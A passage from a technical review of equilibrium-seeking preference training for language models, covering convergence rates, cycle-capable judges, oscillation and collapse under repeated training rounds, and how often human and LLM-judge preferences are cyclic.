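These orders leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be enormous. The sources also disagree about MPO. Zhou and colleagues say it converges linearly to the penalised equilibrium but only eventually to the original one, with no bound on the number of steps.

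OMWU's logarithmic rate depends on the strong assumption that some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. A strict Condorcet winner rules this out, because the only equilibrium then puts all its probability on the winner. So does a single nonsensical answer that loses to all the others. Even without bad answers, the assumption usually fails when the number of answers is even. Every answer has to win exactly half the time against such an equilibrium, and for almost all preference matrices of even size, no mixture of answers meets this condition.

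The constants are also unfavourable. If ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, the bound on the initial phase can grow as ε⁻⁶, and the guaranteed rate afterwards is proportional to ε³. For an equilibrium spread evenly over ten answers, ε is 0.1, so the first factor is a million and the second is one thousandth. Chen and colleagues believe that neither bound is tight.

An earlier theorem does cover a strict Condorcet winner, because it assumes only that the equilibrium is unique. Its bounds depend exponentially on 1/ε, where ε is now defined over only the answers that have positive probability in the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly for a class of algorithms that includes OMWU, even in games with two actions per player. This is consistent with the linear rate, because the constants in that rate can be arbitrarily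 bad for particular games.

In simulated games with ten answers, OMWU converged linearly, while methods with a fixed penalty levelled off at a gap that depended on β. But the team built nearly all these games to have an equilibrium that uses every answer. SPPO, MPO and ONPO did not converge at all. Each of their updates requires solving an optimisation problem. The proofs assume an exact solution, but the simulations approximated it with ten gradient steps. EGPO and OMWU avoid this problem because each update takes a single gradient step. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test OMWU on a language model.

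### Judges that can represent a cycle

An algorithm can find the equilibrium of a cyclic game only if its judge can represent the cycle. A network that reads both answers together can do this, but comparing every pair among K answers takes on the order of K² evaluations. Its output can also depend on the order of the two answers.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the general preference model (GPM), which encodes each answer once, as a vector. In two dimensions, the score of A over B is the product of the vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. A logistic function turns this score into the probability that A beats B. Three vectors of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart, form a cycle in which each answer beats the next about 70% of the time.

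In the General Preference Model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues, swapping two answers reverses the sign of the score, so the order of presentation can't matter. They prove that vectors with 2K dimensions can represent any preference matrix for K answers. On data with cyclic preferences, GPM was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing.

With fewer dimensions, GPM can fail to represent a cycle and a Condorcet winner at once. In two dimensions, an answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, so no answer can beat three others spread around the whole circle. Huang and colleagues prove that GPM has a similar limitation for some cycles in any fixed number of dimensions. Their hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary difference in rewards to GPM's score, so a large enough reward can put one answer above an entire cycle.

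RewardBench 2 tests whether a judge can pick out good answers. With Gemma-2B as the base model, HRC scored 57.6%, GPM 56.4% and a Bradley-Terry model 55.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. The small differences suggest that a judge can gain little on this benchmark by representing cycles.

Huang and colleagues also trained policies against these judges for three rounds and tested them on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which a language model compares each answer with a baseline's. With judges based on Gemma-2B, SPPO scored 40.9% using a Bradley-Terry judge and 42.1% using GPM. Their variant of SPPO, which uses HRC and changes the weights of its two parts over time, scored 46.8%.

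This is weak evidence that the cyclic part helps. In the best-scoring variant, its weight is zero in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the weight of the reward part falls from 2 to 1.58. The policy therefore trained mainly on scalar rewards, and three rounds were too few for the judge to approach the full preference model.

### Tests on language models

The next table gives results for SPPO, INPO, EGPO, Nash Prox and DENPO, a practical version of ENPO. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates corrected for answer length. The SPPO figure comes from another experiment by Huang and colleagues, and the INPO figure from a rerun by Nan and colleagues.

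| Method | Starting model | Judge during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Gemma-2-9B-it | Bradley-Terry reward model | 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 38.4% |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reward model | 45.8% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 28.6% |
| DENPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reward model | 47.9% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 28.6% |
| EGPO | Gemma-2-2B-it | Pairwise preference model | About 77% against the reference model |
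| Nash Prox | Gemma-3-4B | Pairwise preference model | 53.4% against online DPO |

The SPPO score isn't directly comparable with those of INPO and DENPO, because different versions of GPT-4 judged them. Nan and colleagues trained for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. With steps eight times larger and a quarter of the penalty, INPO's score fell to 26.8%, below that of the starting model, while DENPO got its best score. This supports their claim that DENPO is more stable, although DENPO changes both the loss and how answers are sampled during training.

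These step sizes are far outside the range the theory covers. INPO's standard setting corresponds to an η of about 133, while the guarantee for ENPO uses about 0.005 at the same β. If two answers' win rates differed by ten percentage points, the exact INPO update would multiply the odds between them by more than 600,000. In practice, a low learning rate and a single pass through the data keep the model from completing this update. The stability of a real run therefore depends heavily on leaving each update incomplete, which counts as an error in the proofs.

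Zhou and colleagues trained EGPO for ten passes through the data and compared its two best checkpoints with those of other methods. EGPO won 56% to 58% of comparisons against one form of online IPO, 53% to 56% against Nash-MD and 51% to 53% against MPO. Training and the final comparisons used the same preference model as judge, so the results measure how well each method optimises for that judge, not whether people would prefer the answers.

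Zhou and colleagues and Tiapkin and colleagues compute the duality gap only for simulated games, and none of these language-model results measures it. Measuring it for a language model would require training the opponent that does best against that model. A table of win rates gives only a lower bound. An EGPO checkpoint beat one of the Nash-MD checkpoints 56% of the time, so the unpenalised gap of that Nash-MD checkpoint is at least 0.12 under the judge's preferences. No rival in the table beat EGPO, but an untested opponent might.

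Win rates against a fixed baseline can be misleading. Munos and colleagues trained several summarisation models and had PaLM 2, a large language model, compare their summaries. A model trained only to beat the reference model did so 94% of the time, but it won 15% of comparisons against a model trained with RLHF. The best Nash-MD model beat the RLHF model 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that this last comparison isn't fair, because Nash-MD used a preference model and RLHF used a reward model, and they do not present it as proof that Nash-MD is better.

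Most of these tests also provide little evidence about cycles. The reward models that judged SPPO, INPO and DENPO can't represent a cycle. EGPO's judge can, but its majority ranking of the policies was consistent, since EGPO beat MPO, MPO beat Nash-MD, and all three beat the reference model. Zhou and colleagues describe the judge's behaviour as non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model, though this isn't a cycle.

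Online DPO is a useful comparison because it also trains on fresh answers but does not seek the equilibrium. In the experiment by Tiapkin and colleagues, a separate, much larger model judged the results. Online DPO beat the supervised starting model 93.3% of the time, and Nash Prox beat it 94.3%. Nash Prox beat Online DPO in 53.4% of direct comparisons, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. Most of the improvement over the starting model therefore doesn't require a method that seeks the equilibrium.

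Online IPO aims for the penalised equilibrium, yet it won only 47.2% of comparisons against online DPO. Nash Prox, which differs from online IPO mainly in the extra pull towards a recent policy, beat online IPO 56.3% of the time. This suggests the extra stability helped more than the choice of target. Adding the same pull to online DPO would test this more directly, but the comparison does not include that version. It also leaves out EGPO and Nash-MD, because Tiapkin and colleagues estimated that the available implementations would need around 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

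INPO had a larger advantage over exploratory DPO, a version of online DPO that encourages the model to try unusual answers, scoring 45.8% on AlpacaEval 2 to exploratory DPO's 40.8%. Both methods used fresh data and the same judge, so neither fresh data alone nor better handling of cycles can explain the difference. But INPO drew all its training answers from the current policy, while exploratory DPO drew half of them from the reference policy, and the losses differed. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of seeking an equilibrium from the effect of training on better answers.

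## Repeated rounds of training on the model's own answers: settling, oscillation and collapse

Developers often repeat preference training in rounds, each using new comparisons between the latest model's answers. Even if every round reaches its optimum, the model may never settle on one solution, because the model from each round generates the answers compared in the next.

In many pipelines, the latest model also becomes the new reference policy. In *DIVE* (2025), for example, each round's pairs come from the previous model, which also serves as the reference in the DPO loss. Resetting the reference restarts the KL penalty at zero. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) argues for resetting because, when a fixed reference almost never gives the preferred answer, the policy incurs a large penalty for giving it. In the earlier example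 where the reference policy gave the worse answer 100 times as often as the better one, a single round at β = 0.5 still left the worse answer 13.5 times as likely. After a reset and a second round, the worse answer is 1.8 times as likely, and after another reset and a third round, the better answer is 4 times as likely as the worse one.

The same paper shows that resetting the reference every round weakens the penalty over the whole run. The rewards add up, so N rounds with the same reward and penalty β have the same optimum as one round with penalty β/N. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, one round at β = 2 gave the best answer 20% of the time. Four rounds raise this to 66%, and ten to 98%.

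### A model with three controls

Chen and colleagues, whose work on sampling showed how the mix of answers changes IPO's optimum, also study what happens when IPO's output feeds back into the next round. They treat the policy as a table, assume that the preference matrix is known, and solve each round exactly. Three numbers control the process:

- α sets how far the reference follows the current model. At 0 it stays fixed, and at 1 it is the latest model.
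- λ is the share of sampled answers that come from the current model. The rest come from a fixed source.
- β is the strength of the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues use the symbol for the inverse, so a larger β in their formulas means a weaker penalty.

Each round then gives

π_new(y) = π(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(w(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref is the original reference policy and w(y) is the answer's win rate against the current mix of sampled answers.

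With fully on-policy data, this update is the penalised self-play update written in different symbols. If the rounds settle, they settle at the equilibrium of the preference game with a penalty of (1 − α)β. We can find this point by setting π_new equal to π. At α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.01. Letting the reference follow the model therefore weakens the long-run penalty even if β never changes.

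### When the rounds oscillate

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 1/2 + a, and both the original reference and the fixed source of answers are uniform. The balanced policy, which gives each answer a third of the time, is then a resting point. Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable when

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

The two terms have a geometric meaning. Near the balanced policy, the pull of the original reference shrinks any deviation to α times its size. The preference update adds a push at right angles to the deviation, with a size of aλ/(√3 · β) times the deviation's size. By Pythagoras' theorem, each round multiplies the size of the deviation by the square root of the left-hand side. If this factor is more than one, the policy spirals outwards.

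When a = 0.3, each answer beats the next 80% of the time. If α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the balanced policy is then unstable for β below 0.2. With the same settings and β = 0.1, a policy that starts at 40% A, 30% B and 30% C produces A 87% of the time after five rounds, C 80% after seven, B 88% after eight, and A 92% after ten.

A second theorem gives a condition under which the policy converges from any starting point. For this cycle, the condition is α + √3 · aλ/(2β) < 1, which holds in the example if β is above about 0.52. If β is between 0.2 and 0.52, a policy that starts close enough to the balanced one returns to it, but neither theorem covers a policy that starts far away. At β = 0.3, a policy that begins by answering A 98% of the time reaches 37% A, 29% B and 34% C after nine rounds. This suggests that a policy can return to balance from far away, though it is evidence from only one starting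 point.

Using less on-policy data also helps. At β = 0.1, the balanced policy becomes stable once λ falls below 0.5, and training is guaranteed to converge from any starting point when λ is below about 0.19. Fixing the reference (α = 0) doesn't ensure stability by itself, since with fully on-policy data the balanced policy is still unstable for β below 0.17. With α = 1, it is unstable for every β if any data are on-policy, just as plain self-play is unstable at every step size.

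The convergence theorem applies to every preference matrix but becomes much less useful as the number of answers grows. Its general form, which does not depend on the preferences, requires α + λ(K − 1)/(4β) < 1 for K answers. With 1,000 answers, α = 0.5 and λ = 1, β would have to be at least about 500. Training would then change the odds between any two answers by at most 0.4%, however many rounds it ran. The requirement is weaker if most pairs are tied.

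DPO behaves similarly, with 16a² in place of a² in the instability condition. In the example, this raises the threshold for β from 0.2 to 0.8. Near an even split, a change of one percentage point in the win rate changes the Bradley-Terry score by about 0.04, four times the change in the win rate itself, which IPO uses. The condition squares this ratio, which gives the factor of 16. The convergence guarantee for DPO is also far more conservative. With three answers, a uniform fixed source, half the data on-policy and α = 0.5, it requires β above 144 even in the most favourable case.

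### When the policy collapses onto one answer

When preferences contain no cycles, repeated rounds can instead collapse the policy onto a single answer. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A. A's average win rate is then 10 percentage points higher than B's, whatever mix of the two answers they are compared against. At β = 0.1, one round of IPO multiplies the odds of A over B by e, or about 2.7. If the reference is always reset to the latest model, each further round multiplies the odds by e again. Starting from an even split, the policy gives A 99.3% of the time after five rounds, and this share approaches 100% as the rounds continue.

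Chen and colleagues prove this for all strongly transitive preferences, given a small extra condition that rules out ties between neighbouring answers in the ranking. Sampling can't reverse IPO's ranking under these preferences, so every round with α = 1 widens the top answer's lead, and all the probability eventually goes to it. They prove the same for DPO under a similar condition.

A more diverse starting model only delays this. In the two-answer example, starting from a model that gives each answer half the time, instead of one that gives A 90% of the time, adds about two rounds. The starting model affects the odds of A only once, while the preference for A raises them every round. A diverse fixed source of comparison answers doesn't help either, since A beats B by the same margin wherever the answers come from.

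If α is below 1, the original reference keeps some influence and the collapse is never complete. The table shows where the two-answer example settles at β = 0.1.

| α | Final share of A, uniform reference | Final share of A, reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

The choice of reference matters a lot at α = 0.5 and hardly at all at α = 0.9. If the split reflects real differences in taste, the concentration is harmful, as it is with a small β in a single round, because repeated rounds remove an answer that 40% of people prefer.

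### A simulation with HelpSteer scores

Chen and colleagues tested both effects on preference matrices they built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four answers each. For every pair, they picked one of the five criteria at random and used the logistic function to turn the difference in scores into a preference probability. This produced 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They ran the update for 3,000 rounds on each of these and left out the rest.

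In the cyclic cases, the policy oscillated more on average when α was larger or β smaller, though the amount varied widely from case to case. In the strongly transitive cases, the same changes drove the final policy towards a single answer. For DPO, oscillation depended mainly on β and λ, and little on α. Replacing the exact probabilities with estimates from five simulated judgements per pair on two example matrices produced the same patterns, but the timing and size of the swings differed between repeats.

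Averaged over the strongly transitive cases, more on-policy data left the final policy slightly more varied for both IPO and DPO. This contradicts the paper's main text, which says that more on-policy data makes collapse worse. The proof for IPO multiplies the preference term by λ, but the update rule doesn't include this factor. The proof's lower bound on the concentration is still valid for a uniform reference, but its dependence on λ comes from the extra factor, and the bound gives no reason to expect collapse to grow steadily with λ.

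The cycles also arise artificially, because the simulation may compare A with B on correctness, B with C on verbosity, and C with A on coherence. If each annotator chose a criterion at random, the preference probability for every pair would average over all five criteria, which would probably remove many of the cycles. The 118 cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often people's preferences are cyclic. The experiment also didn't involve training a language model, since each "policy" was a list of four probabilities updated by an exact formula.

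### Trials with language models

Experiments with real models show that resetting the reference can help, at least for a while. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) kept the preference data fixed and updated the reference during training. They either blended the current model's parameters into the reference at every step or replaced the reference with the current model at intervals. With 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, the best variants scored 9.5 points higher than ordinary DPO and 15.1 points higher than ordinary IPO on general benchmarks judged by GPT-4.

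Their explanation is that the DPO loss flattens as the gap between preferred and rejected answers grows, which makes it hard for training to reverse a bad trend. A reset returns the gap to zero. Chen and colleagues cite this method as a motivation for α, but their blended reference isn't permanently tied to the original model. It lags behind the policy and can eventually drift as far from the original model as the policy does. The gains show that a limited number of resets can help, but they don't show what many more would do.

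*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) reports three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2-3B, each with new answers and a reset reference model. A 13-billion-parameter reward model chose the preferred answers, and Fu and Xue reversed 10% of its choices to imitate noisy labels. The trained model's win rate against the supervised model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano, peaked in the second round and fell in the third. Fu and Xue attribute the fall to label noise and errors in the reference model that build up over the rounds. A preference cycle can't explain it, because the reward model gives every answer a single score and randomly reversing 10% of the choices doesn't change which answer is favoured on average.

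Their remedy was to make the reference a weighted average of all the models trained so far. When the weights could concentrate on a single model, the win rate was 63.0%. Spreading them more evenly raised it to 68.4%. This supports the idea that a slower-moving reference makes repeated training more reliable, although three rounds are too few to tell whether the process would eventually settle.

The closest match to collapse is in *Progress or Regress?* by Wu, Li and Liu (2024). They repeatedly trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the models' own answers to reasoning and coding problems, using DPO to favour correct answers over incorrect ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 61.8% to 71.0% at its best round. Across the experiments, accuracy tended to level off or dip after four or five rounds, while answers became less varied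 and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems fell.

Chen and colleagues' theory explains only part of this. Two correct solutions to the same problem tie under these labels, so in the idealised model their relative odds would never change. Any loss of variety among correct solutions must therefore have another cause. Work summarised in *No Model Required* (2026) found that retraining on a model's own text can reduce variety without any preference judgements, because rare kinds of text disappear from the samples. Low variety in a finished model also does not show that preference training caused it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of models after a single sequence of training stages. One lost most of its variety during supervised training and the other during DPO, and on a few mathematics and coding tasks DPO restored a little.

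None of these trials shows oscillation, but they were poorly suited to finding it because neither a reward model nor a correctness check can produce a cycle. Most trials were also short. In the example at β = 0.1, the policy near the balanced point takes about five rounds to complete one turn, and Fu and Xue stopped after three. Real rounds also usually end well before the policy reaches that round's optimum, which would make any turn even slower.

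The evidence is firmer for a related process in which a system rewrites its own prompts and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Hamm and Zhang (2026) prove in *TAME* that if a majority vote decides whether each new version replaces the current one, the system can cycle forever even when every vote is exact. Requiring each replacement to raise an average score by more than the measurement error rules out such cycles, but in 13 of 30 runs with a language model, performance on some category of task still dropped substantially at some point while the average rose. This happened in none of the 30 runs that also compared each category with its starting level or its best level so far.

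## Measurements: how often real preferences are cyclic

The results on cyclic games and oscillating rounds matter in practice only if real preferences are often cyclic. A cycle in recorded judgements can arise because one person judges inconsistently, because people who are each consistent disagree in a way that makes the majority preferences cyclic, or because the judgements are noisy. Collecting more judgements of the same pairs removes cycles that come from noise but not the other two kinds.

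### How often chance produces a cycle

Suppose someone compares three answers in pairs and picks each winner by flipping a coin. Two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, one in each direction, so a quarter of such triples are cyclic even though the person has no preferences.

Occasional mistakes also produce cycles. If a person has a definite ranking of three options but gets each comparison wrong with probability e, a cycle appears when only the comparison of best with worst is wrong, or when only that comparison is right. The probability of a cycle is e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e), which simplifies to e(1 − e). With a 20% error rate, 16% of triples are cyclic. If the majority of five judgements decides each pair, the share falls to about 5.5%, and with 15 judgements it falls to 0.4%.

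A real cycle is easier to detect with more judgements per pair. In the earlier cycle with three annotators, each majority is two to one. If a new annotator is picked at random to judge each pair, the three judgements form a cycle one third of the time, only slightly more often than the one quarter expected from coin flips. With many such judgements per pair, the majorities almost always form a cycle.

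The chance rate also depends on the number of answers and on how the judgements are combined.

| Judgements | Answers | Chance of at least one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One coin flip per pair | 3 | 25% |
| One coin flip per pair | 4 | 62.5% |
| One coin flip per pair | 8 | over 99.9% |
| Majority of three random rankings | 3 | 5.6% |
| Majority of five random rankings | 4 | 21.1% |
| Majority of very many random rankings | 3 | 8.8% |

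### Inconsistent individuals

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences is Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. In its main experiment, as described by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) in *Transitivity of Preferences*, Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to cycles. They compared five gambles, in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning, and judged each of the ten pairs 20 times. Someone who ignores small differences in the odds will take the larger prize when two gambles have similar odds, but may take the better odds when they are far apart, which produces a cycle. Tversky counted a person as preferring whichever gamble in a pair they chose more than half the time, and concluded that people could have cyclic preferences.

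Regenwetter and colleagues object that the majorities of one person's choices can form a cycle for the same reason a group's can. In their example, an academic always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she is teaching. She teaches in three buildings over the week, so her ranking of the places changes. Over many meetings she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time and C over A two-thirds of the time, even though she follows a consistent ranking on every occasion.

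Their test checks whether some mixture of consistent rankings could produce the observed choices. If so, the three shares around any loop add up to at most 200%, the same limit that applies to a group of consistent people. The academic's shares add up to exactly 200%. A colleague who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time exceeds the limit, with a total of 210%, although his majority choices contain no cycle.

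Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded the limit somewhere, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. Of 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices, four had significant violations, about as many as one would expect from chance at the 5% level. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people and three sets of gambles. One person exceeded the limit significantly, in two of the sets.

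The repeat experiment shows why raw counts of cycles are misleading. Each person's choices within a set of gambles contain 200 triples, so choosing by coin flip would produce about 50 cycles. Counts ranged from 0 to 55, but the two significant violations occurred at counts of only 29 and 46. Many of the people with high counts may have been close to indifferent between the gambles.

Passing the test doesn't prove that people are consistent. Someone who flips a coin for every choice passes it, because three shares of 50% add up to only 150%. In a 2005 reanalysis, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson also found more support for Tversky's conclusion than for the other explanations they compared. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that those explanations did not include a mixture of consistent rankings.

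Which explanation is right matters less for preference training, because a reward model has to fit the choice probabilities either way. No set of scores can reproduce the academic's probabilities, even if each of her choices was sensible.

### How stable people's labels are

People often change their minds about language-model answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called the answer "much better", but only 58.6% of the time, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better".

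This gives a rough idea of how many cycles noise alone could cause. Two judgements with error rate e differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is twice the probability that such errors produce a cycle among three answers. If 32% of repeated judgements differ, the error rate is 20% and noise would make 16% of triples cyclic. The true figure could well be lower, because people are less likely to confuse the best of three answers with the worst, and because a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. But a language model chose pairs with substantial differences, so labels for more similar answers may be even less stable. The 68% comes from only 75 comparisons, so it is uncertain by at least ten points either way.

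More labels would average out independent mistakes, but not mistakes that lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot from how the question is asked. They found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

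Removing the same number of annotators at random would also reverse some close verdicts, so inconsistency does not account for all of the 18.6%. But if the errors tend in the same direction, a larger panel of the same kind of annotators would repeat them, and the fitted preferences could be wrong even if they contained no cycles.

### Majorities of consistent people

Elections provide the largest body of evidence on group preferences. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, averaging about 1,730 respondents each. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers converted these ratings into rankings. An individual's ratings can't form a cycle, so any cycle had to come from combining different people's rankings.

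Only one election, Peru's 2011 presidential election, lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle. That cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Across all the elections, they found five cycles among 8,099 triples of parties or candidates, or 0.06%. If everyone had ranked the options at random, there would have been about 700 cycles.

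Cycles are rare mainly because voters' rankings have a common structure. People tend to like parties close to them on the left-right scale, so they seldom rank a centrist party last. Close results don't create a cycle without the right mix of rankings. In the Dutch election of 2017, the liberal party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 respondents, and the VVD beat the Greens by eight. Reversing both results would have produced a cycle, but only about 5% of respondents held the one ranking that favours both reversals, with the Greens above the VVD and the VVD above D66.

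In the same data, Borda's rule chose the Condorcet winner 93.4% of the time, so it chose someone else in roughly one election in 15. Reward training favours the Borda winner when all answers are sampled equally often. If opinions about answers resembled opinions about parties, these data suggest that reward training would miss the majority's favourite far more often because of the size of the margins than because of a cycle.

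Tastes may share less structure than political preferences do. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked two panels of five professional designers to compare graphic designs from four image generators. The designers judged them on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each. Majorities formed a cycle on between 6% and 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Five random rankings of four images would produce a cycle 21.1% of the time. All nine rates were lower, but only four were significantly lower.

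For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew panels of the same size from other datasets and found cycle rates of 10.7% for types of sushi, 14.6% for films and 6.0% for photo-style images. They found no cycles within any single designer's judgements of the graphic designs, but the designers kept making comparisons until their ranking was settled, which may have removed any cycles.

Zhu and colleagues infer too much when they conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking and do not belong to factions with different tastes. They argue that factions would push the cycle rate above chance, but if two factions rank the images in exactly opposite orders, the majority always follows the larger faction and there are no cycles. The panels were also small, and 47% of the pairs split three to two, so one designer switching sides would have reversed the majority on those pairs. Some of the cycles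 would probably disappear with a larger panel. The theorem by Liu and colleagues that cycles become near-certain as the number of answers grows likewise depends on a fixed number of labelers.

Direct counts of cycles in people's judgements of language-model answers are scarce. Counting them requires at least three answers to the same prompt, judgements of every pair, and a record of who judged each pair. Many datasets lack at least one of these. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT ranked the answers, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) notes that the PRISM dataset assigns only one person to each conversation, while HelpSteer2 releases combined scores without identifying the annotators. The HelpSteer cycles in the earlier simulation came from how it mixed criteria, so they don't show how often people's judgements are cyclic.

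Ordinary disagreement is better documented. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons of language-model answers, two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. Jha found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. When the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This much disagreement makes cycles possible, but as the elections show, it doesn't make them likely.

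### AI judges

Language models now supply many of the preference labels used in training, and researchers have measured cycles in models' preferences more often than in people's. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three models' answers to each AlpacaEval prompt in pairs. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents from SummEval, a dataset of news summaries.

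*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent judges, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on sets of four answers. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-Max to compare seven models' answers to each AlpacaEval question. The reported rates of cyclic preferences range from under 1% to 68%.

| Study | Judge | Answers per prompt | What the rate counts | Rate |
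|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | Prompts with a cycle | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | Prompts with a cycle | 20.9–22.9% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 4 | Prompts with a cycle | 5.0% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | Prompts with a cycle | 8.2% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, judging coherence | 8 | Triples that are cyclic | 0.8–4.1% |
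| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, judging coherence | 8 | Documents with a cycle | 33–50% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | 7 | Answers that belong to a cyclic group | 68% |

Much of this range comes from whether the researchers counted cyclic triples or documents with at least one cycle. Each document's eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a low rate per triple produces a cycle in many documents. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 0.8% of triples were cyclic. If those cycles were spread at random, about 36% of documents would contain one, close to the actual 33%. With Mistral Small, 4.1% of triples were cyclic. A random spread would put a cycle in about 90% of documents, but only 50% had one, because the cycles were concentrated in a few documents. In the worst one, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic.

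Measuring the share of answers that belong to cyclic groups gives even higher figures. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently except for preferring the worst to the best, only one of the 21 comparisons contradicts the ranking and five of the 35 triples are cyclic. Yet all seven answers belong to a single cyclic group, so the rate is 100%.

The measured rate of cycles also depends on how ties are treated. Yu and colleagues show each pair to the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. A tie counts as a link in both directions, which can complete a loop. If A beats B but C ties with both, their method puts all three in a cyclic group. A judge with a consistent ranking could produce this result if C lies between A and B and the judge can't detect small differences. Liu, Zhang and colleagues exclude ties from loops, which lowers their rate.

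Many ties and reversals come from position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the answer in a particular position. If a judge always picks the first answer and the order is random, each comparison is a coin flip and a quarter of triples are cyclic. Jha found that three open-weight judges reversed their verdict on between 24% and 45% of pairs when he swapped the order. Even when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts over both orders, its cycle rate was close to the coin-flip level. They suggest that the model could not tell the answers apart well enough for quality to outweigh its biases.

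Cycles were also more common when the answers were similar in quality. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate was 4.0% when the three models clearly differed in strength and 8.5% when they were closely matched. On-policy training compares answers from one model, which are often similar in quality, so its cycle rate may be nearer the upper end of the measured rates.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts. This is reassuring for leaderboards but less so for training, because a policy learns which answer to give to each prompt. Cycles that cancel out in the average could still affect what it learns for a particular prompt.

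### Whether the judges' cycles are noise

Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat cycles as random errors. Their method discards the verdicts that conflict with an approximate best overall ranking, then computes rewards from the rest. A model trained on these rewards scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, compared with 52.0% for the best alternative way of computing rewards. Each score is uncertain by about one point, so this is weak evidence that removing cycles helps.

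Other attempts to remove cycles also did little to bring judges closer to people. Yu and colleagues trained a small judge on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts after filtering out those that caused cycles. The judge's cycle rate fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but its agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Gupta and Kumar found that repairing the cycles in their data did not consistently bring the judges' rankings closer to people's. If cycles are noise, they seem to account for only a small part of the judges' errors.

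In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that noise is not the whole explanation. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They repeated every comparison many times with different wordings and in both orders.

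Chawla and colleagues then tested for strong transitivity, a condition on winning margins that all Bradley-Terry preferences meet. A single ranking with independent noise on each item's score would also meet it, apart from sampling error. In nearly all cases the violations were too large for sampling error to explain, and they remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking.

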